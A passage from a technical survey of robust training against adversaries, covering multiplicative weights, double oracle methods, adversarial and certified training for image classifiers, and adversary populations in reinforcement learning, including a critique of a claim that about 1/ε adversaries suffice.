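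min F_S + √(2 ln k / T).

Reaching an error of ε takes 2 ln(k)/ε² rounds, whatever the shape of the loss. With ε = 0.1, that is about 920 rounds for 100 adversaries and about 2,760 for a million. The sampling argument showed that 691 models suffice for a million adversaries, but not how to find them. This method finds a sufficient set, but it uses about four times as many models. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of k, but each round still requires evaluating all k adversaries.

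Finding a single robust model rather than a random mixture of models can be NP-hard, even when exact training on any weighted average is easy. For classifiers, averaging the predictions of all T models often avoids this problem. Cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, is convex in the predictions, so the averaged classifier's loss is no higher than the models' average loss. This holds even though the loss is not convex in the networks' weights.

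The paper tests the method on images of handwritten digits, using four sets of four corruptions. After 50 rounds, the average loss of the individual networks on the worst corruption was between 1.25 and 1.31. Averaging their predictions reduced the worst-case loss to between 0.19 and 0.34. The method also beat training with fixed, equal weights, which suggests that adjusting the weights helps even with only four adversaries.

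When Φ is convex and the loss is concave in φ, the paper drops the list of adversaries. The adversary follows the gradient in φ instead of changing weights, and the error still shrinks like 1/√T. For other losses, a weighting can include only adversaries already on the list.

### The double oracle algorithm

The double oracle algorithm finds randomised solutions without a fixed list, by growing one list of models and another of adversaries. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, extend it from finite games to continuous losses on compact sets. Each round has three steps:

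1. Solve the finite game between the two lists by linear programming, which gives a mixture p of models and a mixture q of adversaries.
2. Search Θ for the model with the lowest average loss against q, and search Φ for the adversary that causes the highest average loss against p.
3. Stop if these two losses differ by at most ε. Otherwise add the new model and the new adversary to their lists.

The two losses in step 3 bound, from below and above, the best value that a randomised learner can achieve. The loss against q is a lower bound, because the learner can do no better if the adversary plays q. The loss against p is an upper bound, because the learner can guarantee it by playing p. When the two bounds differ by at most ε, the learner's mixture is within ε of the best.

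In one of the games that Adam and colleagues solve, θ and φ lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is

f(θ, φ) = 5θφ − 2φ² − 2φθ² − θ.

The best single model is θ ≈ 0.21, with a worst-case loss of about −0.09. The best mixture puts probability 0.78 on θ = 1 and 0.22 on θ = −1, and its average loss is at most −0.48 against any adversary. The exchange method would search for the single model, while double oracle finds the mixture.

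Adam and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds for every positive ε, but they give no rate. The gap between the two bounds can widen temporarily. If the loss is Lipschitz in both arguments, the packing argument gives a rate. Whenever the gap exceeds ε, at least one of the two new losses differs from the value of the finite game by more than ε/2. Either the new adversary is then more than ε/2L from every adversary already on the list, or the new model is more than ε/2G from every model already on the list. The number of rounds is therefore at most the sum of two packing numbers, that of Φ at distance ε/2L and that of Θ at distance ε/2G, and the latter is enormous for a neural network.

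In the experiments, double oracle converged much faster than fictitious play, an older method in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. The games were small, and when each side chose a single number, Adam and colleagues searched a uniform grid for the best responses. In larger problems, the search for each side's best response must be global, and the search over Θ amounts to training a network to optimality. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the approach beyond two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

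### A finite list of policies

In reinforcement learning, a list can also help the learner choose a policy after deployment. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot whose attacker falsifies its observations. A policy trained for the worst attack may be too cautious when the attack is weak or absent. The learner therefore trains K policies in advance and, after each episode (one run of the task), raises the probability of choosing those that have earned high rewards.

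Their measure of success is regret, the reward that the best fixed policy would have earned minus the reward actually earned. Each episode has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose that for every attacker, some policy on the list comes within δ of the best possible reward. Over T episodes, the expected average regret is then at most

2H√(K log K / T) + δ.

With five policies, the first term falls to a tenth of the maximum reward after about 3,200 episodes.

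To build the list, Liu and colleagues repeatedly add the policy with the greatest advantage over every mixture of the existing policies, where each comparison uses the attacker most favourable to the new policy. They stop when this advantage is at most δ, so each policy they add beats every earlier one by more than δ against some attacker. The policies therefore form a δ-packing if the distance between two policies is their largest difference in reward over all attackers. This is like the distance D between adversaries, but with the roles of policies and adversaries swapped.

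Liu and colleagues prove that for any δ > 0, some finite K is enough. The proof divides the possible rewards against each deterministic attacker into intervals of length δ. Their model has finitely many states and attackers, so there are finitely many combinations of intervals. Eventually two policies must fall into the same combination, which means they earn nearly the same reward against every attacker.

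The theorem gives no useful bound on K. With two states, ten steps and δ = 1, there are about a million deterministic attackers, so there are roughly 10^1,000,000 combinations. Some problems have no small bound. Liu and colleagues construct an example with two states and two actions in which any list of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4 for some attacker. For H = 20, closing the gap takes more than a million policies. With that many policies, the first term of the regret bound falls to a tenth of the maximum reward only after about 6 billion episodes.

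Much shorter lists worked well in simulation, where Liu and colleagues trained five policies for each of four robots. Under the strongest attack, their two-legged walker earned an average reward of 5,803, compared with 2,722 for the best of three earlier methods. With no attack, it earned 6,319, compared with 4,178. The improvement was much smaller for HalfCheetah (4,411 against 4,269), and one earlier method did better on that robot under a different attack. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods on all four robots under the strongest attack.

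Training took about twice as long as with the earlier methods. It used gradient methods to find each new policy, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the experiments. Choosing among the policies took up to 800 episodes, which is acceptable only if the robot can survive its early mistakes.

### Grouping adversaries by severity

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) reduces a continuum of adversaries to a finite number of types. In its setting, an attacker may take over one member of a team of agents. The attacker's goal is unknown and need not be to do as much damage as possible.

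Kazari and Dán first train a reference policy for the team without an attacker. Let V_max be the team's expected reward when all members cooperate, and V_min its expected reward when a captured member does as much damage as it can. The severity of an adversary is the fraction of the range V_max − V_min that the reference team loses to it. They divide severity into K equal bands and train the worst adversary within each. With five agents and four bands, this gives 20 types of attack, plus the case of no attack. The team trains against all of them and learns to estimate which type it is facing.

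For example, suppose V_max = 100 and V_min = 20. An adversary that reduces the reference team's reward to 70 has severity 30/80 = 0.375, which puts it in the second of four bands. The reference policy earns at least 60 against every adversary in that band. A policy trained for the worst case in the band therefore also earns at least 60, and no policy can earn more than 100, so its regret is at most 40. In general, the regret for band k is at most

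k(V_max − V_min)/K,

provided that the agents can observe the full state.

This guarantee is weaker than that of a cover. As K grows and the bands narrow, the bound for the adversary in the example approaches 30, the amount the reference team already loses to it, rather than zero. In the most severe band, the bound is always the full range of 80. Adversaries of equal severity can also require opposite responses, for instance if one blocks the left door and the other the right. The bound also applies to a policy trained for a known band, but the deployed team has to work out which band it is in.

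The experiments give stronger support for the method. Kazari and Dán used four bands and tested the team against adversaries it had not trained against. In a StarCraft II battle with five agents, the team won 72% of games against an adversary trained to minimise its reward. The best earlier method won 35%, and a team trained specifically against that adversary won 75%. Against an adversary that also tried to avoid detection, the three win rates were 52%, 27% and 83%. In a battle with ten agents, the team's lead over the best earlier method was smaller, at 89% to 79% against the reward-minimising adversary.

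To test whether the bands themselves mattered, Kazari and Dán also trained the five-agent team against four fixed adversaries, chosen for their varied behaviour. Its win rates fell to 42% against the reward-minimising adversary and 14% against the stealthier one. The team's win rate against the reward-minimising adversary also depended heavily on the number of bands, rising from 16% with three to 72% with four and 79% with five. In the ten-agent battle, win rates were between 87% and 89% with three, four or five bands.

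Attacks on several agents at once are harder to cover, because the number of possible groups of captured agents grows rapidly. Kazari and Dán trained a ten-agent team to withstand attacks on three of its members. When the three captured agents worked to minimise the team's reward, the team lost every game, and so did the teams trained by two earlier methods.

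## Gradient search instead of a list: evidence from image attacks

The exchange method keeps every adversary it finds, and its guarantee depends on a global search in each round. Adversarial training is the standard way to make image classifiers robust. At each training step, it instead searches locally, by gradient ascent, for a new attack on the current model, adjusts the model to reduce the loss against that attack, and then discards the attack.

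Keeping the attacks would bring little benefit, because the worst perturbation of an image changes as the network's weights change, and an attack that fooled the network early in training may soon be harmless. The learner would also have to store a separate list for each of tens of thousands of training images.

Mądry and colleagues search by projected gradient ascent. If each pixel value may change by up to ρ, the search starts at a random point of Φ and repeats the step

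φ ← clip(φ + a · sign(∇f(θ, φ))),

where the gradient is taken with respect to φ. The step moves every value by a in the direction that increases the loss, and clipping returns any change larger than ρ to the limit. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, pixel values run from 0 to 255. Training used ρ = 8 and seven steps of size 2, so the search could move each value by up to 14, most of the way across the permitted range of 16. With the update of the weights, this makes eight gradient computations per training step instead of one. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several starts per step, because the search begins from a new random point the next time the same image comes up.

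The learner then holds φ fixed and follows the gradient in θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and φ is the only global maximiser, because the gradient of f(θ, φ) in θ is then also the gradient of F. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training. If φ is only a local maximiser, the update lowers the loss at φ but may raise it at a higher peak elsewhere.

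The attack also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. A one-step attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 56.1%, a seven-step attack to 50.0% and a twenty-step attack to 45.8%. A better search might lower it further.

Mądry and colleagues searched from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found similar local maxima. By the argument for random draws, with δ = 10^−6, this many starts rule out a higher peak only if at least one start in about 7,200 would reach it. In thousands of dimensions, the fraction of starts that reach a higher peak could easily be smaller.

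### Counting perturbations of an image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so φ consists of 3,072 numbers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each may change by up to 8/255 in either direction. Eight intervals of length 2/255 cover that range, so a sup-norm net of radius 1/255 needs 8^3072 points, or about 10^2774, for a single image. Its error bound Lr would still be L/255.

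Stored images contain only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the adversary has at most 17 choices for each value and Φ is already finite. But Φ can have up to 10^3780 members, which is too many to list.

Listing the attacks becomes practical when a few parameters describe them, because there are far fewer to list. Rotating an image and shifting it horizontally and vertically takes three parameters (d = 3), however many pixels the image has. These transformations can turn a black pixel white, so they lie far outside the cube of small pixel changes, but a person still recognises the picture.

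### Rotations and translations

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared a list with gradient search on these attacks. It appeared at a conference in 2019, and its networks date from that period. The adversary could rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images and 24 pixels for the larger ImageNet photographs.

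They tried three kinds of search. The grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 transformations. The gradient attack took 200 steps from a random start, each 1% of the parameter range. The "worst-of-10" attack drew ten transformations at random and kept the most damaging. For networks with standard training, the accuracies were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
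|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as one random transformation, and ten random draws did far more. Gradient search does poorly because the loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many low local maxima, and on MNIST it also has large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having so few parameters makes these obstacles worse. With pixel attacks, by contrast, gradient ascent consistently reaches high losses, while searching a list is hopeless.

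Ten draws work well when harmful transformations are common. If 20% of the transformations fool the network on some image, ten draws find one with probability 89%, but if only 1% do, the probability is about 10%. Most images had few harmful transformations, while a substantial minority were misclassified at 20% or more of the grid points. This explains why the worst-of-10 attack is strong but still weaker than the grid search.

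The grid gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a harmful transformation can lie between grid points. Its angles are 2° apart, and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in a similar setting, and accuracy fell only slightly. The paper also confirmed that grid search finds more adversarial rotations and translations than gradient methods do.

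Later experiments on rotation alone fit the same pattern. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 30°. With only one parameter to search, random angles reduced its accuracy to 21.6%, nearly as low as the 21.4% reached by the better of two adaptive attacks, one of which used gradients.

Training on the full grid would have taken hundreds of times as much computation, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, drawn anew each time an image was used. This took about six times as long as standard training. Accuracy against the grid attack rose from 26.0% to 97.3% on MNIST, from 2.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 52.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy on untransformed images hardly changed.

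On the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from training on transformed images at all. Training on one random transformation per image gave 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it gave only 32.9%, so nearly all of the improvement there came from choosing the worst of ten. Engstrom and colleagues also took a majority vote over the network's predictions for several random transformations of each test image. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this raised accuracy against the grid to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

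### From sampled transformations to a certificate

None of these attacks can prove that a network is robust, because a harmful angle may lie between two tested ones. A proof needs a bound on how much can change between neighbouring samples. Such a bound extends the check of F(θ) from a finite list to all of Φ, for a trained network and a single image. This is feasible when the attack has only one or two parameters.

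*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) bounds each pixel's value separately. Its system, DeepG, divides the range of angles into intervals. Within each interval, it computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits one straight line below those values and another above them. DeepG then uses a Lipschitz bound to find an upper limit on how far the true value can cross each line between samples, and shifts the line outward by that amount.

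In their worked example, the rotation angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 radians. At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.9φ. Between the samples, the pixel's value could fall below this line by up to 0.08. Subtracting this amount and a numerical tolerance of 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the interval.

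The lines for all the pixels enclose every rotated image, and a separate program called a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the right label throughout the enclosure. The Lipschitz constant here describes how fast a pixel can change with the angle. It follows from the geometry and the image, and is much easier to bound than the Lipschitz constant of a network. For rotations of up to 30°, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST images that the network classified correctly without rotation.

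Li and colleagues take a different route, which uses a cover directly. They replace the classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random Gaussian noise to the image and returns the most likely label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the most likely label has probability at least p and every other label at most q, then no change to the image of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) · (z(p) − z(q))

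can alter the answer, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

Suppose we rotate the image by m sampled angles, and the smoothed classifier gives the right label each time, with a radius of at least R. If every other rotation of the image is within a distance r < R of a sampled one, then every rotation gets the right label. The sampled images are then an r-cover of all the rotated images, with distance measured between images. The argument doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the network, because the noise guarantees the radius R.

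To bound r, Li and colleagues place further angles between the sampled ones and apply a Lipschitz bound to the remaining gaps. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 sampled angles with 200 finer points in each gap. Only the 556 sampled images go through the classifier, which saves computation because each may require up to 10,000 noisy copies. The roughly 110,000 finer points require only comparisons between images.

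On ImageNet, the method certified 30.4% of test images against every rotation of up to 30°, with a 0.1% chance of error from the random noise. It lowered accuracy on unrotated images to 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the undefended network still classified 37.0% of images correctly. This is above the certified figure, but a better attack could reduce it, whereas the 30.4% holds against any attack within the range.

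Certificates have since become much faster to compute. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replace DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. In one dimension, they need at least

N = L · (length of the interval) / 2ε

equal pieces to bound the error between samples by ε, which is the covering number of the interval at radius ε/L. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, their method certified 98% of images in 0.40 seconds each, where DeepG took 211 seconds for the same result. All the images that the network classified correctly without rotation received certificates.

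The width of the intervals mattered more than the number of samples in them. The method certified 86% of images with ten 6° intervals and 98% with sixty 1° intervals. Ten samples in each 1° interval were enough to fit the lines. When the image can shift along two axes, the intervals become squares and their number multiplies. A range of one pixel either way on each axis, divided into steps of 0.2 pixels, already gives 100 squares.

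*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to movements of the camera around a flat object, such as a road sign or runway. Turning the camera sideways changes the perspective, unlike rotating the image within its plane. For an MNIST network, 76% of images received a certificate for turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. For a runway-visibility classifier for pilots, only 1% of test images received certificates against rotations of up to 1°.

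The bounds on pixel values include images that no camera movement could produce, and they loosen as the range grows, so these low figures do not show that the networks fail so often. Durand and colleagues note that dividing the range into smaller intervals is the usual remedy, as Cohen and colleagues found for rotations.

### One targeted attack per class

For pixel changes, *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) combines gradient search with a very short list. For each image, the method runs one targeted attack per class, which tries to make the network output that label. Training then minimises the largest loss on the resulting list φ₁, …, φ₁₀.

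The largest of ten losses equals the maximum of the weighted average Σ tⱼ f(θ, φⱼ) over non-negative weights tⱼ that sum to 1. This average is linear in the weights, and therefore concave, so every local maximum of the adversary's new problem is a global one. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that, for smooth games that are concave on the adversary's side, their method reaches an approximate stationary point, where neither side can gain more than ε, to first order, by moving a unit distance. This takes on the order of ε^(−3.5) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Their method's robust accuracy was comparable to the best at the time.

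*A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020) uses the same list. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) and ten gradient steps per targeted attack, its model reached 38.5% robust accuracy and 82.6% ordinary accuracy.

There is a sound reason to make one attack per class. Let sⱼ be the network's score for class j, and let y be the correct class. The network makes a mistake when some wrong class has sⱼ > s_y. Suppose that each targeted search found the global maximum of sⱼ − s_y over Φ. The nine attacks on the wrong classes would then decide exactly whether any permitted perturbation fools the network. They would also nearly determine the cross-entropy loss, which is

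ln(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s_y)),

summed over the wrong classes. If m is the largest of the nine maxima, the worst-case loss is at most ln(1 + 9e^m), and the list attains at least ln(1 + e^m). The two differ by less than ln 9, or about 2.2.

But the targeted searches use gradient ascent in 3,072 dimensions, so each can stop at a local maximum. Dividing the search by class replaces one hard maximisation with nine that are just as hard. The convergence theorem covers only the concave problem over the weights, and it holds no matter how poor the attacks on the list are.

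The list also doesn't cover Φ in any useful sense. A list with a covering radius below 8/255 in the sup norm would need at least 2^3072 members, one for each corner of the cube, because any two corners differ by 16/255 in at least one coordinate. Any shorter list leaves some perturbation at a distance of 8/255 or more, and the unperturbed image alone covers the whole cube at radius 8/255. Ten targeted attacks therefore give no better Lr bound than the unperturbed image does. Any robustness they produce comes from the search that finds them, and only experiments can measure it.

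### Dimension and unfamiliar attacks

Whether a list is practical depends on the number of parameters the adversary controls. Engstrom and colleagues apply the same grid of 775 transformations to an ImageNet photograph with about 268,000 colour values as to a digit with 784 pixels. Image size matters only because the range of shifts grows with it. Keeping the shifts 1.5 pixels apart on ImageNet would take 33 values along each axis, or about 34,000 transformations.

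Each additional parameter also makes certification harder. Balunović and colleagues combined rotation of up to 5° with 5% changes in scale and contrast and a slight change in brightness. DeepG certified 34.0% of correctly classified MNIST images against this four-parameter attack, compared with 87.8% against rotation alone over a range six times as wide. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison is only rough.

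A small worst-case loss over Φ, whether established by a list or by gradient search, implies little about attacks outside Φ. If an outside attack is at distance s from Φ and the Lipschitz bound extends that far, the loss it causes is at most F(θ) + Ls. This can be useful when s is small, but a rotation is very far from any small change in pixel values.

Experiments show failures at both distances. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Under the grid attack, a network trained this way was 1.2% accurate on MNIST, compared with 26.0% for a network with standard training. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 6.0% and 2.8%, respectively. When the adversary combined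 pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can fail even within Φ. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks, which produce a very restricted set of perturbations. When the permitted changes were large, the networks learned to handle those perturbations but had no robustness to the multi-step search.

Training against both pixel changes and shifts can help. Balunović and colleagues tested MNIST networks against shifts of up to two pixels. Random attacks succeeded on 52% of images after standard training, 45.5% after training against pixel changes, 4% after training on random shifts, and 1% after training on both. The combination also raised the share of certified images from 46.5% with random shifts alone to 77%, so robustness to pixel changes made the network easier to verify.

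Some protection carries over to attacks that training never included. Li and colleagues trained networks against combinations of blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then tested them on about 20 other kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10 their network was 67.4% accurate, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network and 65.6% for AugMix, a leading defence against such corruptions. On ImageNet its accuracy was 21.9%, above the undefended network's 18.3% but below AugMix's 25.7%. These figures are averages over natural corruptions, and no adversary chose the worst one for each image.

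Robustness can also depend on how the attack fills the empty corners left by rotating an image, for example with black or with a reflection of the picture. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with one of these fillings lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. When the filling was chosen at random for each training image, the resulting network roughly matched the better of the two specialised networks in each test.

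## Populations of adversaries in reinforcement learning

Robot control has a version of training by gradient search. The adversary is usually a neural network that reacts to the robot's movements and keeps its weights from one training step to the next. This amounts to a set of one adversary that changes during training. Later methods train several adversaries at once, and Dong and colleagues argue that about 1/ε of them are enough to estimate the worst case to within ε.

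### One learned adversary

Pinto and colleagues' method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), alternates between training the robot's policy for some iterations against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against the frozen policy. The adversary earns whatever reward the robot loses. The designer chooses where the adversary can push. It pushes on the foot of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on the torso and both feet of the two-legged Half-Cheetah. The maximum force determines how large Φ is. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

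"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies per task from different random starting weights, then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies withstood these new adversaries better than ordinarily trained policies did, and also coped better with changes in mass and friction. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored higher than the best ordinary one on Half-Cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614).

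A policy trained this way may still be robust only to that particular adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may lose its balance when the wind stops.

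Let θ be the robot's sideways push and φ the wind's, both between −1 and 1, and let the loss be (θ + φ)². The robust choice is θ = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1. Suppose the adversary starts with some φ above zero. Gradient ascent takes it to φ = 1, the robot moves towards θ = −1 to cancel the wind, and the loss falls towards zero. The adversary stays at φ = 1, which is a local maximum of the loss for every θ above −1. Training appears to have succeeded, but the opposite wind, φ = −1, would cause a loss of almost 4.

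Vinitsky and colleagues tested for this failure by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in random seed. Each policy earned a high reward against its own adversary but a much lower one against adversaries from other runs. Those adversaries all belonged to Φ, so training had settled in a poor local optimum.

### Sampling from a population

As a remedy, Vinitsky and colleagues propose RAP (robustness via adversary populations). It starts with several randomly initialised adversaries and draws one uniformly before each episode. During the episode, the drawn adversary adds its action to the robot's, which ranges from −1 to 1, and can change it by at most 0.25. At the end of each training iteration, every adversary learns from the episodes it took part in.

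In the wind example, suppose each adversary is equally likely to start on either side and moves to the nearer extreme before the robot reacts. Three adversaries all end up on the same side with probability 1/4, and ten do so with probability 1/512. Otherwise both winds are present, and the robot cannot cancel both.

However, the average over a population is not the worst case. With two adversaries at φ = 1 and one at φ = −1, the average loss is

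(2(θ + 1)² + (θ − 1)²)/3,

which is smallest at θ = −1/3. The wind at φ = −1 then causes a loss of about 1.78. This is much better than 4, but training on the larger of the two losses would give θ = 0 and a loss of 1.

RAP's objective does not reward variety among the adversaries. In this example they stay different only because they get stuck at local maxima. If all three searched globally at θ = −1/3, they would all choose φ = −1, and the robot would again face a single wind. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noisy gradients to keep the population diverse, and found this sufficient for their purposes.

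They trained policies with populations of one, three and five adversaries. They also compared domain randomisation, which draws the robot's mass and friction at random before each episode and trains for a good average. The table gives the average reward over ten seeds on eight test tasks, in which some parts of the robot's body have unusually high friction and others unusually low friction:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
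|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population clearly helped on Hopper and Half-Cheetah but made hardly any difference on Ant, a four-legged robot. Domain randomisation did best on two of the robots but failed on Half-Cheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction and gave up performance over the rest of the range. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range of training frictions from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy there too.

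For Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the population size up to eleven, at which point their machines ran out of memory. Robustness increased up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. Adding an adversary to a fixed list can only make F_S more accurate, so covering cannot explain the decline. Robustness probably declined because every population had the same total amount of simulation, which left less training data for each adversary in a larger population. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this but did not establish it.

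They also say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. They suggest that the population may approximate an optimal mixture of adversaries. In the wind example, equal probabilities of φ = 1 and φ = −1 give every θ an average loss of θ² + 1, so no policy can get below 1, the robust optimum, which is not true of any single wind. Their other suggestion is that a larger population is more likely to contain a strong adversary.

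### The claim that 1/ε adversaries suffice

Dong and colleagues call their population a herd, and they offer a theory of how large it should be. The theory begins with a fixed list of adversaries and measures distance by D, the largest difference in loss that two adversaries cause over all models. Their Theorem 1 assumes that no two adversaries are more than r_max apart. If S is a maximal ε-packing, the theorem states that

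- S has at least r_max/ε members, rounded up,
- S is also an ε-cover, and
- F_S(θ) is within ε of F(θ) for every θ.

Dong and colleagues read this as showing that the number of adversaries needed is about O(1/ε), which means at most a constant times 1/ε.

The accuracy claim is correct, because every maximal packing is a cover. But the theorem does not show that about 1/ε adversaries are enough. That would require an upper bound on the size of the packing, and the theorem gives only a lower bound, so the packing could be much larger.

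The lower bound is also wrong as stated. Since r_max only has to be at least as large as every distance, doubling it would double the required number of adversaries without changing the packing. The bound fails even if r_max is exactly the largest distance. Let the loss be f(θ, φ) = φ for φ between 0 and 1, so D(φ, φ′) = |φ − φ′| and r_max = 1. For ε = 0.4, the theorem requires at least three members, but {0.4, 0.85} is a maximal packing with only two. Its members are 0.45 apart, the first is within 0.4 of everything from 0 to 0.8, and the second is within 0.4 of everything from 0.45 to 1.

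If the adversaries form a connected set in D, a corrected lower bound is r_max/(2ε). Each ball of radius ε is at most 2ε across, so a chain of m overlapping balls spans a distance of at most 2εm. Without connectedness there is no such bound. For example, if Φ contains only two adversaries, with constant losses of 0 and 1, the maximal packing has two members however small ε is.

Dong and colleagues derive their lower bound from the fact that balls of radius ε/2 around the members of the packing do not overlap. In the volume argument, the same fact gives an upper bound that grows like (1/ε)^d.

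A second example shows how far the true number can be from 1/ε. Let the robot's point θ and the adversary's point φ lie in the d-dimensional cube [0, 1]^d, and let the robot's reward be the largest difference between their coordinates, ‖θ − φ‖∞. The robot tries to stay away from the adversary, which tries to get close. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The distance D(φ, φ′) is ‖φ − φ′‖∞, because a robot at φ earns 0 against φ and ‖φ − φ′‖∞ against φ′. The diameter is therefore 1 for every d.

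For any θ, the worst adversary is φ = θ, and the robot's reward is 0. On a finite list, its lowest reward is the distance from θ to the nearest member. The list is therefore accurate to within ε at every θ only if every point of the cube lies within ε of a member. By comparing volumes, the list needs at least

(1/2ε)^d

adversaries. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is 5^10, or about 9.8 million, although 1/ε is only 10. A grid of 5^10 points achieves the bound. A maximal packing, which is what the theorem asks for, has at least that many members and can have as many as 10^10.

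Estimating the optimal value to within 0.1 takes as many adversaries as the full cover. A robot trained on a shorter list finds a point more than 0.1 from every adversary on it, so its worst-case reward appears to exceed 0.1. The true worst-case reward is 0 for every θ, so the trained policy is no worse than any other. But the theorem guarantees accuracy at every θ, which requires the full cover.

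A count of 1/ε is right for one-dimensional adversaries, but the adversaries in these experiments have far more dimensions. Dong and colleagues list networks with three layers of 256 units, which have 131,072 weights between those layers alone. Many choices of weights produce nearly the same behaviour, which makes a cover in D smaller, but nobody has shown that its size falls close to 1/ε.

### Random adversaries and trained adversaries

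Theorem 2 in the same paper replaces the packing with independent random draws. It considers one fixed θ, whose loss has Lipschitz constant L in φ, and assumes that for some constant c, every ball of radius r around the worst adversary has probability at least cr. The estimate F_S(θ) is then within ε of F(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − cε/L).

For small ε, the right-hand side is about (L/cε) · ln(1/δ), so the number of draws grows like 1/ε. This is the usual hitting-probability calculation, with cε/L as the probability that one draw lands close enough.

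The dependence on 1/ε comes from the assumption that the probability is proportional to the radius. Uniform sampling satisfies this assumption with c = 1 when φ is a single number between 0 and 1. In that case, with L = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, the theorem requires 270 draws. In ten dimensions, the assumption fails because the probability near a corner of the cube is r^10 instead of r.

A distribution concentrated near the worst adversary could satisfy the assumption in any dimension, but constructing one requires knowing roughly where that adversary is, and it moves as θ changes during training. In the example where the adversary chases the robot, every point of the cube is the worst adversary for some θ, and no single distribution can be concentrated near all of them. The ten-dimensional cube divides into 5^10 smaller cubes, each a ball of radius 0.1, and at least one must have probability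 at most 5^−10, or about 10^−7. For the assumption to hold at all their centres, c can be no more than about 10^−6. Dong and colleagues say that a distribution satisfying the assumption is often hard to construct, and that L is hard to estimate.

They therefore let the adversaries learn, as RARL and RAP do. Their Lemma 3 states that, for a herd of any size m,

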